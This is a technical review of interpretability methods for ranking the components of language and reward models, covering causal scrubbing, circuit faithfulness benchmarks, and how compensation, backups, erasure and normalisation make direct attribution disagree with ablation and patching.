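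Causal scrubbing only swaps activations between inputs with exactly the same value of the feature, so a response of 143 tokens needs another of 143 tokens. Nadaf's collection has fewer than 1,400 responses per model, so some lengths would probably have no match. Grouping lengths into bands would help, but the experiment would then test the bands rather than the exact length.

### Brackets

Redwood Research first tried the method on a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each. In the team's explanation, three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.

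Recovered performance was 88% after adding an account of how the first two heads get their information, 84% after instead adding an account of the remaining head, and 72% after adding both. More detailed explanations permit more replacements, so their errors accumulate.

The 72% is hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote of such percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The score depends on the choice of baseline. The intact model's loss was 0.0003, the scrubbed model's was 1.22, and the baseline with shuffled labels was 4.30. But only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57. With that as the baseline, the score would be about −113%. The explanation still captured something, since the scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always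 answering "unbalanced". Its loss was high because it assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

A readout helped improve the explanation. In an early version, the first two heads only compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The team plotted how strongly one of these heads pushed the output towards each answer, and found that it pushed towards "unbalanced" on strings that began with a closing bracket, even when the numbers matched. Adding the check on the first bracket to the explanation raised the recovered performance from 88% to 93%, before the team added finer details.

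### Where attention patterns misled

Readouts were less reliable in the second experiment, which *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes in full. The experiment tested *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if "Dursley" has already appeared, which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", the model should predict "ley" after a second "Durs".

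According to the standard explanation, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "ley" records that "urs" came before it. At the second "urs", an induction head in the next layer attends to the position with this record and copies "ley" to the output.

The team studied a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They chose two induction heads and one previous-token head by looking at attention patterns, a readout of how much weight each position gives to the others. The patterns fitted the standard explanation well. The team then tested that explanation with causal scrubbing on web text, using contexts that ended in tokens after which induction often helps. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and running the induction heads on unrelated text raised it to 0.213. Scrubbing under the standard explanation recovered only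 35% of the difference.

Scrubbing the explanation's claims separately showed that its account of what the induction heads search for was the weakest. That account recovered 51%, compared with 79% for what they match against and 90% for what they copy. Attention patterns had shown where the heads attended, but not everything that determined it. The induction heads also drew on the last three tokens, and on first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. An explanation that included these sources recovered 91%, and a more specific version recovered 86%.

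The 35% means that a plausible explanation based on a readout left out most of what these heads contributed to performance. This doesn't show that the attention patterns were wrong, or that lenses or direct attribution would have failed in the same way.

### False explanations that pass

Causal scrubbing can reject an explanation but can't prove one. A false explanation can pass because features are perfectly correlated, as in the length example, or because errors cancel. A 2023 critique, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, constructs a program that should add up a list of numbers but always returns a total that is 2 too high. The last number is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a false hypothesis says that the program ignores it.

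Scrubbing replaces that last number at random. Half the time the value stays the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which lowers the error to 0, and a quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, which raises it to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

The critique recommends checking individual examples, where the changes would be obvious. One commenter defended averages, arguing that some of a model's behaviour is random interference, which a useful explanation needn't reproduce. That is reasonable for explaining why a model does well overall. But an auditor of a reward model usually also needs to know which response scores higher in each pair, so the gap for each pair matters more than the average.

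Scrubbing based on a false explanation can improve the model's performance. Some components weaken a behaviour, like the heads in GPT-2 that make the correct name less likely in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. If an explanation leaves these components out, scrubbing disables them and the remaining components look more effective than they are. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add details to an explanation to see whether its score changes, but hadn't worked out how to do this in general.

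Vague explanations also pass too easily. In the critique's example, a program tests whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for positive numbers. The hypothesis that it tests whether $x_0 > x_1$ gets a perfect score because the answers are always the same, even though the program actually compares the numbers' reciprocals. Likewise, the hypothesis that all 64 components together compute the score would recover 100% for Skywork without explaining anything.

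Causal abstraction is a stricter test. It changes a variable in the supposed algorithm, makes the matching change in the network, and checks that both give the same new output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the supposed algorithm and uses it only to choose replacement inputs. To test the length hypothesis with causal abstraction, the auditor would have to predict how many points a response gains when A and B receive information from a longer response.

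### From scrubbing to circuit scores

Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing for larger models. Shlegeris blamed the effort of implementing it, the poor scores explanations received, and a lack of interest in checking them. Redwood Research itself stopped working on interpretability a few months later, partly because of these results. Others have used the method successfully on toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

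The amount of computation required is another problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the number of routes through a transformer grows exponentially with its layers. In a model like Skywork, each of the 64 components can read from all earlier ones, which gives $2^{64}$ routes even at a single token position. It is still feasible to test a hypothesis that names only a few routes, but not a detailed account of the whole model.

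Researchers more often test a *circuit*, a set of components or connections thought to perform a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure its *faithfulness*, the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains. This is simpler than scrubbing because it doesn't test what information each part carries.

Miller and colleagues found that the score depends heavily on how the ablation is done. The best-known circuit, for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, originally scored 87% in a test that replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages at specific token positions. Using values from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every position. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median score well above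 100%, while some other versions fell below 0%. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

The choice of replacement can change which circuit is correct. In a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one connection carries only information about token positions. This information is the same for every input, so the connection matters under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. It belongs in the circuit only if the task includes working out positions. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but Miller and colleagues showed that each had found the right circuit for the kind of replacement it used.

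A faithful circuit can also be larger than necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) examined six published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections made little difference in two of them.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to make such scores comparable by fixing the tasks, models and replacement inputs. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top share $k$ as a circuit $C_k$ and gives everything else its value from a matched prompt with a different answer. With $m$ as the logit difference between the two answers, $N$ as the full model and $\varnothing$ as the model with everything replaced, faithfulness is

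$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The main measure of accuracy is the average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes, $\int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$, so lower is better.

The benchmark includes one readout, information flow routes, which keeps a connection if the sender's output vector closely resembles the receiver's input vector. The table compares it with interventions and gradient estimates of their effects.

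| Ranking method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Gemma-2 2B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
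| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |

The readout did worse than random on three of the benchmark's eleven combinations of model and task, and far worse than attribution patching on nearly all of them. But the benchmark scores every method by intervention, which favours methods that estimate the same intervention. Even attribution patching scored much lower on GPT-2 small (0.29) when it used average values as replacements.

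Direct attribution would be at a further disadvantage in such a test because a circuit has to carry information all the way from the tokens to the output. If an auditor kept only the late MLPs that direct attribution ranks highest in Skywork, their inputs would come mostly from the other response, so they could pass on little information about the original one. A poor score wouldn't mean that the MLPs' measured contributions to the reward were wrong.

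Exact patching's poor result on Qwen is more surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also note that patching measures the effect of changing one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Ranking connections by their individual effects is therefore not enough to explain the model's behavior, even when each effect is measured exactly.

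*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers a later competition on the same benchmark. It reports gains from combining several rankings and from dropping connections whose effects changed sign between samples. It also reports the average of $f$ itself. On the IOI task in Gemma-2 2B, circuits from attribution patching with integrated gradients averaged 3.20, so they favoured the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model did. The distance from 1 penalises such circuits, so it is the better measure for an auditor who wants to understand a reward model's actual behaviour.

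### Scrubbing and reward models

No published study appears to have run causal scrubbing on a reward model, or to have compared its results with a ranking from a lens or direct attribution on the same model. The bracket experiment comes closest, but it used a readout to improve a hypothesis and didn't compare rankings.

The closest work on reward models, *RewardExplainer* (2026), tests explanations by editing the text. It adds a supposedly rewarded feature to the lower-scoring response, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and checks whether both scores move as expected. For the length hypothesis, this would mean padding the lower-scoring response and shortening the other. If the edits change nothing else, this test can show that a reward model responds to length, but not whether the early or the late MLPs are responsible.

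## Why the two rankings differ

Readouts and interventions measure different quantities, so they would rank components differently even if researchers agreed on every choice described so far. Causal analysis has standard definitions of both quantities, which a researcher can use to work out how far the rankings should differ in a given model and to separate the causes of the difference.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

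Let $c$ be a component's output on some input, and let $M(c)$ stand for the outputs of all later components when this component outputs $c$. The score depends on both, so write it as $r(c, M(c))$. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three effects of replacing $c$ with another value $c'$:

$$\text{total} = r(c, M(c)) - r(c', M(c'))$$

$$\text{direct} = r(c, M(c)) - r(c', M(c))$$

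$$\text{indirect} = r(c, M(c)) - r(c, M(c'))$$

With these signs, a component that raises the score has a positive effect. (McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order.) An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, a researcher makes the same replacement but holds every later component at its original output. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the component's original output but gives the later components the outputs they would have had after the replacement.

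With the final normalisation scale $s$ fixed, direct attribution equals the direct effect of replacing a component's output with zero. Setting $c$ to zero while holding the later components still removes this component's term from the score and no other:

$$\text{direct} = r - \left(r - \frac{\tilde w \cdot c}{s}\right) = \frac{\tilde w \cdot c}{s}.$$

Replacing a component's output $c$ with a nonzero $c'$ gives a direct effect of $\tilde w \cdot (c - c')/s$. McGrath and colleagues treat the $c'$ term as negligible when $c'$ comes from a well-chosen unrelated prompt. It isn't negligible in a preference pair, where $c'$ is the component's output on the other response. The direct effect is then roughly the difference between the two responses' attributions, which is the readout Nadaf ranked.

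Because the score is a sum, the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect when the scale $s$ is fixed. So if a readout and an ablation cover the same token and use the same replacement, they differ by the indirect effect and any change in $s$.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared logit lens readouts with direct effects for individual neurons in one late MLP of GPT-2. It used the logit lens to read what each neuron contributed to the output, then measured each neuron's direct effect by patching only the path from that neuron to the output. The two sets of results had the same pattern and differed only in magnitude.

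### A toy model

Suppose a model has three parts. The early part outputs $x = 1$, which the reward head doesn't read. The middle part outputs $m = 2x = 2$. The late part outputs $l = x(5 - m) = 3$, and the reward is $m + l = 5$.

| Part | Readout (direct effect) | Indirect effect | Effect of removal (total effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Late | 3 | 0 | 3 |

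Setting $x$ to zero makes $m$ and $l$ zero too, so the reward falls to 0. Setting $m$ to zero raises $l$ from 3 to 5, so the reward stays at 5. Setting $l$ to zero leaves only the 2 points from $m$, so the reward falls to 2.

The readout ranks the parts late, middle, early, while removal ranks them early, late, middle, a rank correlation of −0.5. Neither column contains an error and the model has no noise, so better measurement couldn't make the rankings agree.

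The columns also have different sums. The readouts add up to 5, the reward, because they divide it among the parts. The removal effects add up to 8 because they count the late part's 3 points twice, once for the late part and once for the early part it depends on, so an ablation result isn't a share of the reward.

### Effects that pass through later components

The early part has no direct effect but a large total effect. A readout ranks such components too low to predict the effect of removing them. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in a language model, where ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The effects of very late layers were almost entirely direct, since few components come after them. The large effects of the first layers in Skywork fit this pattern, although misaligned tokens may have inflated them.

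Indirect effects can also cancel, in which case both methods rank an early component low. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can strongly affect a second component that strongly affects the score, yet have almost no total effect on the score.

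Mueller found a practical case in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had mapped the features that help the model continue a numbered list. The map included a feature in a late attention layer that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no features that explained what activated it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new map showed features for particular numbers in the first layer, number sequences in the second, and increasing sequences in the third. An auditor who wants to know how a reward model detects an error may likewise have to measure effects on both the score and the component that detects the error.

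### Compensation

In the toy model, the late part compensates for the loss of the middle part. Such compensation lowers a component's rank under intervention but leaves its readout unchanged.

McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. At the last token, they computed the direct attribution of each attention and MLP layer, then replaced the layer's output with its value on 15 other prompts. Both measurements used the logit of the model's top token minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

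Ablating a layer was expected to do at least as much damage as the attribution implied, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it did less. The two measurements correlated poorly except in the late layers.

To find out why, they recomputed every later layer's attribution after each ablation. In one example they ablated the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 increased its contribution, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They then added up the changes across all later layers:

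$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{k \text{ later}} \left(\text{attribution of } k \text{ after ablation} - \text{attribution of } k \text{ before}\right).$$

Compensation tracked a layer's original direct effect most closely for the attention in layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. This measures how predictable compensation was, not how large it was. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that contributed 2 points would appear to contribute about 0.6 in an ablation.

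Compensation changes the ranking only because some components lose a larger share of their effect than others. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the amount of compensation varies a great deal. They ablated single attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, replacing each head's output with its output from other texts, and measured the logit of the correct next token. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

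Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed partial self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, later components restored almost nothing. On others, they overcorrected, so the model predicted better without a head that had been helping. For one head in Pythia-410M with a substantial direct effect, direct effect and ablation effect had no clear relationship. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation ranking with a fixed adjustment, and a ranking from a single preference pair may reflect how much compensation happened to occur on that pair.

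### Backups that a single ablation misses

A component that compensates may do little until something else fails. The best-studied examples are in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where three "name mover" heads write the correct name to the output. Earlier researchers had also identified eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed the three name movers. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the name movers were removed and the backups were held at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

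The toy model behaves the same way. Removing the middle part alone doesn't reduce performance, and removing the late part alone reduces it by 3, but removing both reduces it by 5.

Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for one component at a time on the intact model can reliably find such backups. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and a useless component have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. The proof covers readouts and single ablations alike. Their own method removes a known group $S$ first, then asks how much the effect of each remaining component $u$ has grown:

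$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}.$$

Measuring how much each head grew after the group was removed separated the eight backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. But the researcher has to know which group to remove. In tests on other mechanisms, the average rank agreement between growth and directly measured repair was only 0.12.

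Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched the same model's heads with values from prompts that contained three different names. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they seem to contribute alongside the name movers instead of replacing them. The effects of other backups did change once the name movers were gone. One head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another's went from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24).

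Compensation depends strongly on the direction of patching. Inserting the clean output of one name mover, L9H9, into a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Removing that output from a clean run lowered it by only 0.294, ranking the head 12th.

Redundancy can hide the importance of a whole group of components from individual ablations. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied transformers trained on two algorithmic tasks and found that removing a set of early components together did 14 times the damage that their individual ablations predicted. The gradient-based attribution Ye tested overrated early components and underrated late ones, which is the reverse of direct attribution's bias. Evidence against one kind of attribution therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

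### Erasure

An ablation can also have a small effect because later components were already erasing most of the ablated component's output. Direct attribution does not account for this erasure, so its ranking overstates the effect of removing the component.

Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. The table compares this circuit, with $x = 1$, to one in which the later component is a backup that contributes 0.7 only when the early one fails.

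| | Backup | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both components working | 1 | 0.3 |
| Readout of the early component | 1 | 1 |
| Readout of the later component | 0 | −0.7 |
| Effect of removing the early component | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Effect of removing the later component | 0 | −0.7 |

The early component has the same readout and the same ablation effect in both circuits, so these two numbers can't distinguish backup from erasure. The later component's readout can distinguish them, because an eraser already contributes negatively in the undisturbed run. Erasure also reverses the ranking by absolute size, since the early component has the larger readout (1 against 0.7) but removing the eraser has the larger effect (0.7 against 0.3).

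Researchers can look for opposite contributions, a warning sign of erasure, without intervening. In the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues studied, the attributions of the head that wrote the output and the heads that erased it had a correlation of −0.70 across text samples. But a negative correlation doesn't prove erasure. As Rushing and Nanda point out, a third component further upstream could drive both contributions in opposite directions, in which case removing the writing head wouldn't remove the opposing contribution.

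Much of the compensation in Chinchilla came from several late MLPs that lowered the logit of the model's top token less after an ablation than before it. Changes in other attention layers contributed considerably more when McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers. For layer 23, where the response was most predictable, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

Rushing and Nanda traced some of this to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, they ablated one late attention head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. In more than 40% of those cases, just one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt, at least in Pythia-160M. For one head in that model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed by small amounts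 that largely cancelled out.

### Whether the opposition exists before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation is the ordinary behaviour of components that were already opposing the ablated one, not a special reaction to damage. If they are right, studying compensation can reveal how a model normally works.

They studied four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether a statement was true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons, the "core", that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then varied the core's signal gradually instead of deleting it. If the core's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner,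 setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{(a + a') - 2v}{a' - a}.$$

The dose is 1 at the natural value, 0 halfway between the two statements and −1 at the partner's value. At each dose they measured how much a later neuron, or another fixed direction in the weights, contributed to the verdict. They compared the results with a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda.$$

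Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, so they contributed more to the right verdict as the core's signal weakened. The other 16 had positive slopes, so they passed on the core's signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. If a component had switched on only after serious damage, its contribution would have stayed flat and then risen.

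A component with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the verdict in the clean run, because its contribution also depends on the constant. With $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, the component contributes −1 in the clean run, so it opposes the verdict. With $\text{own} = 2$ and the same slope, it contributes 0 in the clean run and 2 at a dose of zero, as a dormant backup would. The linear law therefore allows for the backups that Gong and colleagues describe and rules out only a sudden switch. In the toy model, the late part's contribution, $5 - m$, is also linear in $m$ with a negative slope, yet the part contributes 3 points before anything is removed.

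The evidence covers one task and one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. The responses level off outside the natural range of activations, so the line doesn't describe extreme interventions.

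The dose formula may also explain some of the scatter in studies of self-repair. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −3, well past the partner's value. On the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of +3, which strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Averaging over both would make the later components' response look erratic even if each component responded linearly to the dose.

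### Changes in the normalisation scale

The effects so far pass through later attention and MLP components. The final normalisation can respond to an ablation as well, even when no component comes after the one that a researcher removes. Let $a$ be the component's direct attribution, $s$ the original scale and $s'$ the scale after removal. If nothing else responds, the change in the score is

$$\Delta r = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)(r - b_r) - \frac{s}{s'}\,a.$$

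Removing a component usually shortens the residual vector, so $s'$ is smaller than $s$ and normalisation scales up the remaining contributions. For example, if a component has an attribution of 0.5, $r - b_r = 15$, and the scale changes by 2%, the score falls by only $0.51 - 0.30 = 0.21$. The rescaling offsets more than half of the component's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda derived this formula for language models and estimated that the scale makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call the figure a rough guide because they had to cap the ratio at 0 and 100% on each token to keep extreme values from dominating. How often the scale fell depended on what replaced the head's output. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the scale fell on 91% when they substituted the head's output on other text and on all of them when they substituted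 zero.

In a reward model, the direction of this distortion depends on the sign of the score. If $r - b_r$ were −15 in the example, the same removal would lower the score by 0.81 instead of 0.21. The training loss doesn't fix the zero point of the score, so two reward models with identical preferences could show different ablation effects for similar components. Measuring the change in the score gap between responses cancels this offset, provided the scale changes by the same proportion on each response.

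Normalisation doesn't account for most of the compensation in the other studies. When Gong and colleagues held the scales fixed, the IOI backups kept about 80% of their growth. Ahmad and colleagues could attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling. Their lower figure is consistent with the 30%, because they swapped one or two neurons between matched statements, which need not shorten the vector.

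A change in scale is also an unlikely explanation for the last MLP in Skywork, whose readout was 5.60 although patching it had almost no effect. If the preferred response scored 20 points above $b_r$, the scale would have to fall by 28% to cancel a loss of 5.60. Patching in the same MLP's output from another response wouldn't normally reduce the scale that much, because the two outputs are probably similar in size.

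### Different token positions

The remaining cause is that Nadaf's readout and patches use different token positions. Patching more positions favours early components in the intervention ranking. A first-layer MLP can affect the score through every token it processes, because later attention carries the information forward. The last MLP affects the score only at the last token, which the patch may not have included.

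The rankings can disagree without this mismatch. McGrath and colleagues measured attribution and ablation at the same token and still found poor agreement in most layers. But the mismatch may have made the disagreement on Skywork larger.

Nadaf's explanation, that parallel paths compensate, is plausible for many components, but the reported experiments don't test it. A test could start by patching only the last token while holding the later components and the scale fixed, which should nearly reproduce the readout. Letting the scale vary, then letting the later components vary, and finally patching earlier tokens as well would show how much each step changes the ranking.

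### Whether a replaceable component is important

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect is important or irrelevant when the rest of the model fully compensates for its loss. More experiments can't answer this, because both answers fit every measurement equally well, so the choice between them depends on why someone wants to know.

An auditor who plans to remove a bias by deleting a component needs the ablation result. If the toy model's middle part rewarded length, deleting it would not help on that input, because the score would still be 5. But the same result would mislead an auditor who wants to know how the model arrived at the score, because the middle part supplied 2 of the 5 points, and the late part adds its extra 2 points only after the deletion.

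Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet most people would say that Suzy broke it. Mueller treats backup heads and the Hydra effect as cases of this pattern. If both rocks hit at the same moment, removing just one throw would not save the bottle, so testing one cause at a time finds no cause. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed example of this second pattern in a large language model, and noted that the effects of redundant components more often add up, so each component has a measurable effect.

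Another approach treats responsibility as a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. Any one of the winner's voters could have changed the 6–5 result by switching. In the 11–0 election, a voter's switch would matter only if five others had switched first, so each voter gets less responsibility, but not zero. A component whose removal matters only after a backup has failed would similarly get partial responsibility. McGrath and colleagues suggest using this branch of causal theory to divide credit between a layer and whatever compensates for it.

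Rushing and Nanda think the practical harm is limited for researchers who only need to decide which components belong in a circuit. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effects rarely changes that decision. A ranking is less robust because, with 70% compensation, a component that contributes 2 points falls below one that contributes 1 point and has no backup.

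A component's importance can even change sign, from helpful to harmful, depending on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the published IOI circuit and the 118 outside it. Ablating the outside heads at all positions lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. As a result, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference less (by 3.68) than ablating the circuit alone (by 4.75).

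## How often the rankings differ in language models

No survey gives an overall rate at which readouts and interventions disagree. Barez and colleagues warn that a readout can find information that a model never uses, but they don't estimate how often this happens. Averaging results across individual studies wouldn't give an overall rate either, because the studies rank different units, from single features to whole layers, and compare different pairs of methods.

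Four studies report how well two rankings of the same model's parts agree. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) ranked the attention heads of a language model by direct attribution and by exact activation patching. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in Llama-3.1-70B. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, made the same comparison in two models that control robots. The numbers in the table are Spearman coefficients.

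| Model | Units ranked | Rankings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with 1,600 heads | Attention heads | Direct attribution and exact patching | No correlation |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Autoencoder features | Weight in a truth probe and gradient of the answer | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attention heads | Attribution patching and exact patching | 0.60 |
| GR00T N1.7 (robot control) | Attention layers | Attribution patching and exact patching | 0.97 |
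| π0.5 (robot control) | Attention layers | Attribution patching and exact patching | 0.10 |

Only the 1,600-head comparison tests a readout against an intervention, as Nadaf did on Skywork, where the average was −0.26. The results for Llama and the robot-control models measure the error of a gradient estimate, so they don't provide evidence about direct attribution.

### Direct attribution against ablation and patching

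*Characterize Then Distill* patched all 1,600 heads at each of ten decisions, but all ten came from a single text. A larger run gave a median Pearson correlation of −0.32 between direct attribution and a gradient estimate. This result is harder to interpret because the code for the main attribution pass kept only each head's direct path, so the negative correlation probably doesn't reflect effects through later components.

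Such effects do explain a mismatch in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studied why language models write the wrong sign in mathematics. In a Gemma model, the late attention heads' direct attributions to the written sign's lead were close to zero, so ranking the heads by them gave a nearly arbitrary order. Ablating the heads still changed the lead, because later MLPs respond to their outputs. The study therefore relied on ablation for this model.

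The best-documented case of agreement is *successor heads*, attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found them by reading the weights. They passed each token's embedding through the first MLP, the head's own weights and the unembedding matrix, then checked whether the next item in the sequence scored highest among the items of that sequence. In Pythia-1.4B, head L12H0 passed this test most often. On all 64 prompts they collected that required the next number or letter of a list, removing this head's direct effect lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head's.

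That test held later components fixed, so Gould and colleagues also measured total effects. They ran the model on 128 passages of ordinary text, found the tokens where ablating L12H0 increased the prediction loss, and calculated what share of the increase came from cases of succession.

| Replacement for the head's output | Share by direct effect | Share by total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Its output on random text | 33% | 30% |
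| Its average output | 38% | 27% |

The gap between 33% and 30% depends on the replacement, and grows to 11 percentage points with the average. These percentages describe which kind of text the head helps with, so they don't show that its direct and total effects are equally large. The head's less common uses changed more. Under random replacement, its share for completing acronyms fell from 11% by direct effect to 6.5% by total effect. Through later components alone, the head helped more with predicting some larger item in a sequence (11%) than with predicting the next one (5.8%).

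*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found similar agreement in a transformer that fills digits into a grid. Direct attribution indicated that one head lowered the logits of digits already in its three columns. Replacing the head's output with its mean produced a suppression gap of 1.43 logits in those columns, compared with −0.17 in a control region. Like the successor-head result, this confirms what a chosen head does, but neither study ranked all heads by both methods.

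A large direct contribution doesn't guarantee a large effect, even for heads that promote the right answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tested models on finding a fact in a long text. It scored each head by how much of its contribution to the answer's logit came from the fact's position, compared with other positions. Mean-ablating the top-scoring heads sharply reduced answer quality on 800 test questions. Ablating the lowest-scoring heads did no more damage than ablating random heads, although their absolute contributions were as large as those of the top-scoring heads. A ranking by absolute contribution would have put both groups near the top, so the readout predicted the effect of ablation only when it accounted for where each contribution came from.

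### Studies that use both methods without comparing rankings

Many circuit studies use both direct attribution and patching but never calculate how well they agree. In Bhattacharyya and Wein's study of "able" and "unable", patching attention outputs at the last token changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer mainly in the later middle layers, and patching MLP outputs hardly changed it. Direct attribution also highlighted much earlier layers that favoured "unable" whatever the right answer was. Patching will miss this preference because it is nearly the same in both runs.

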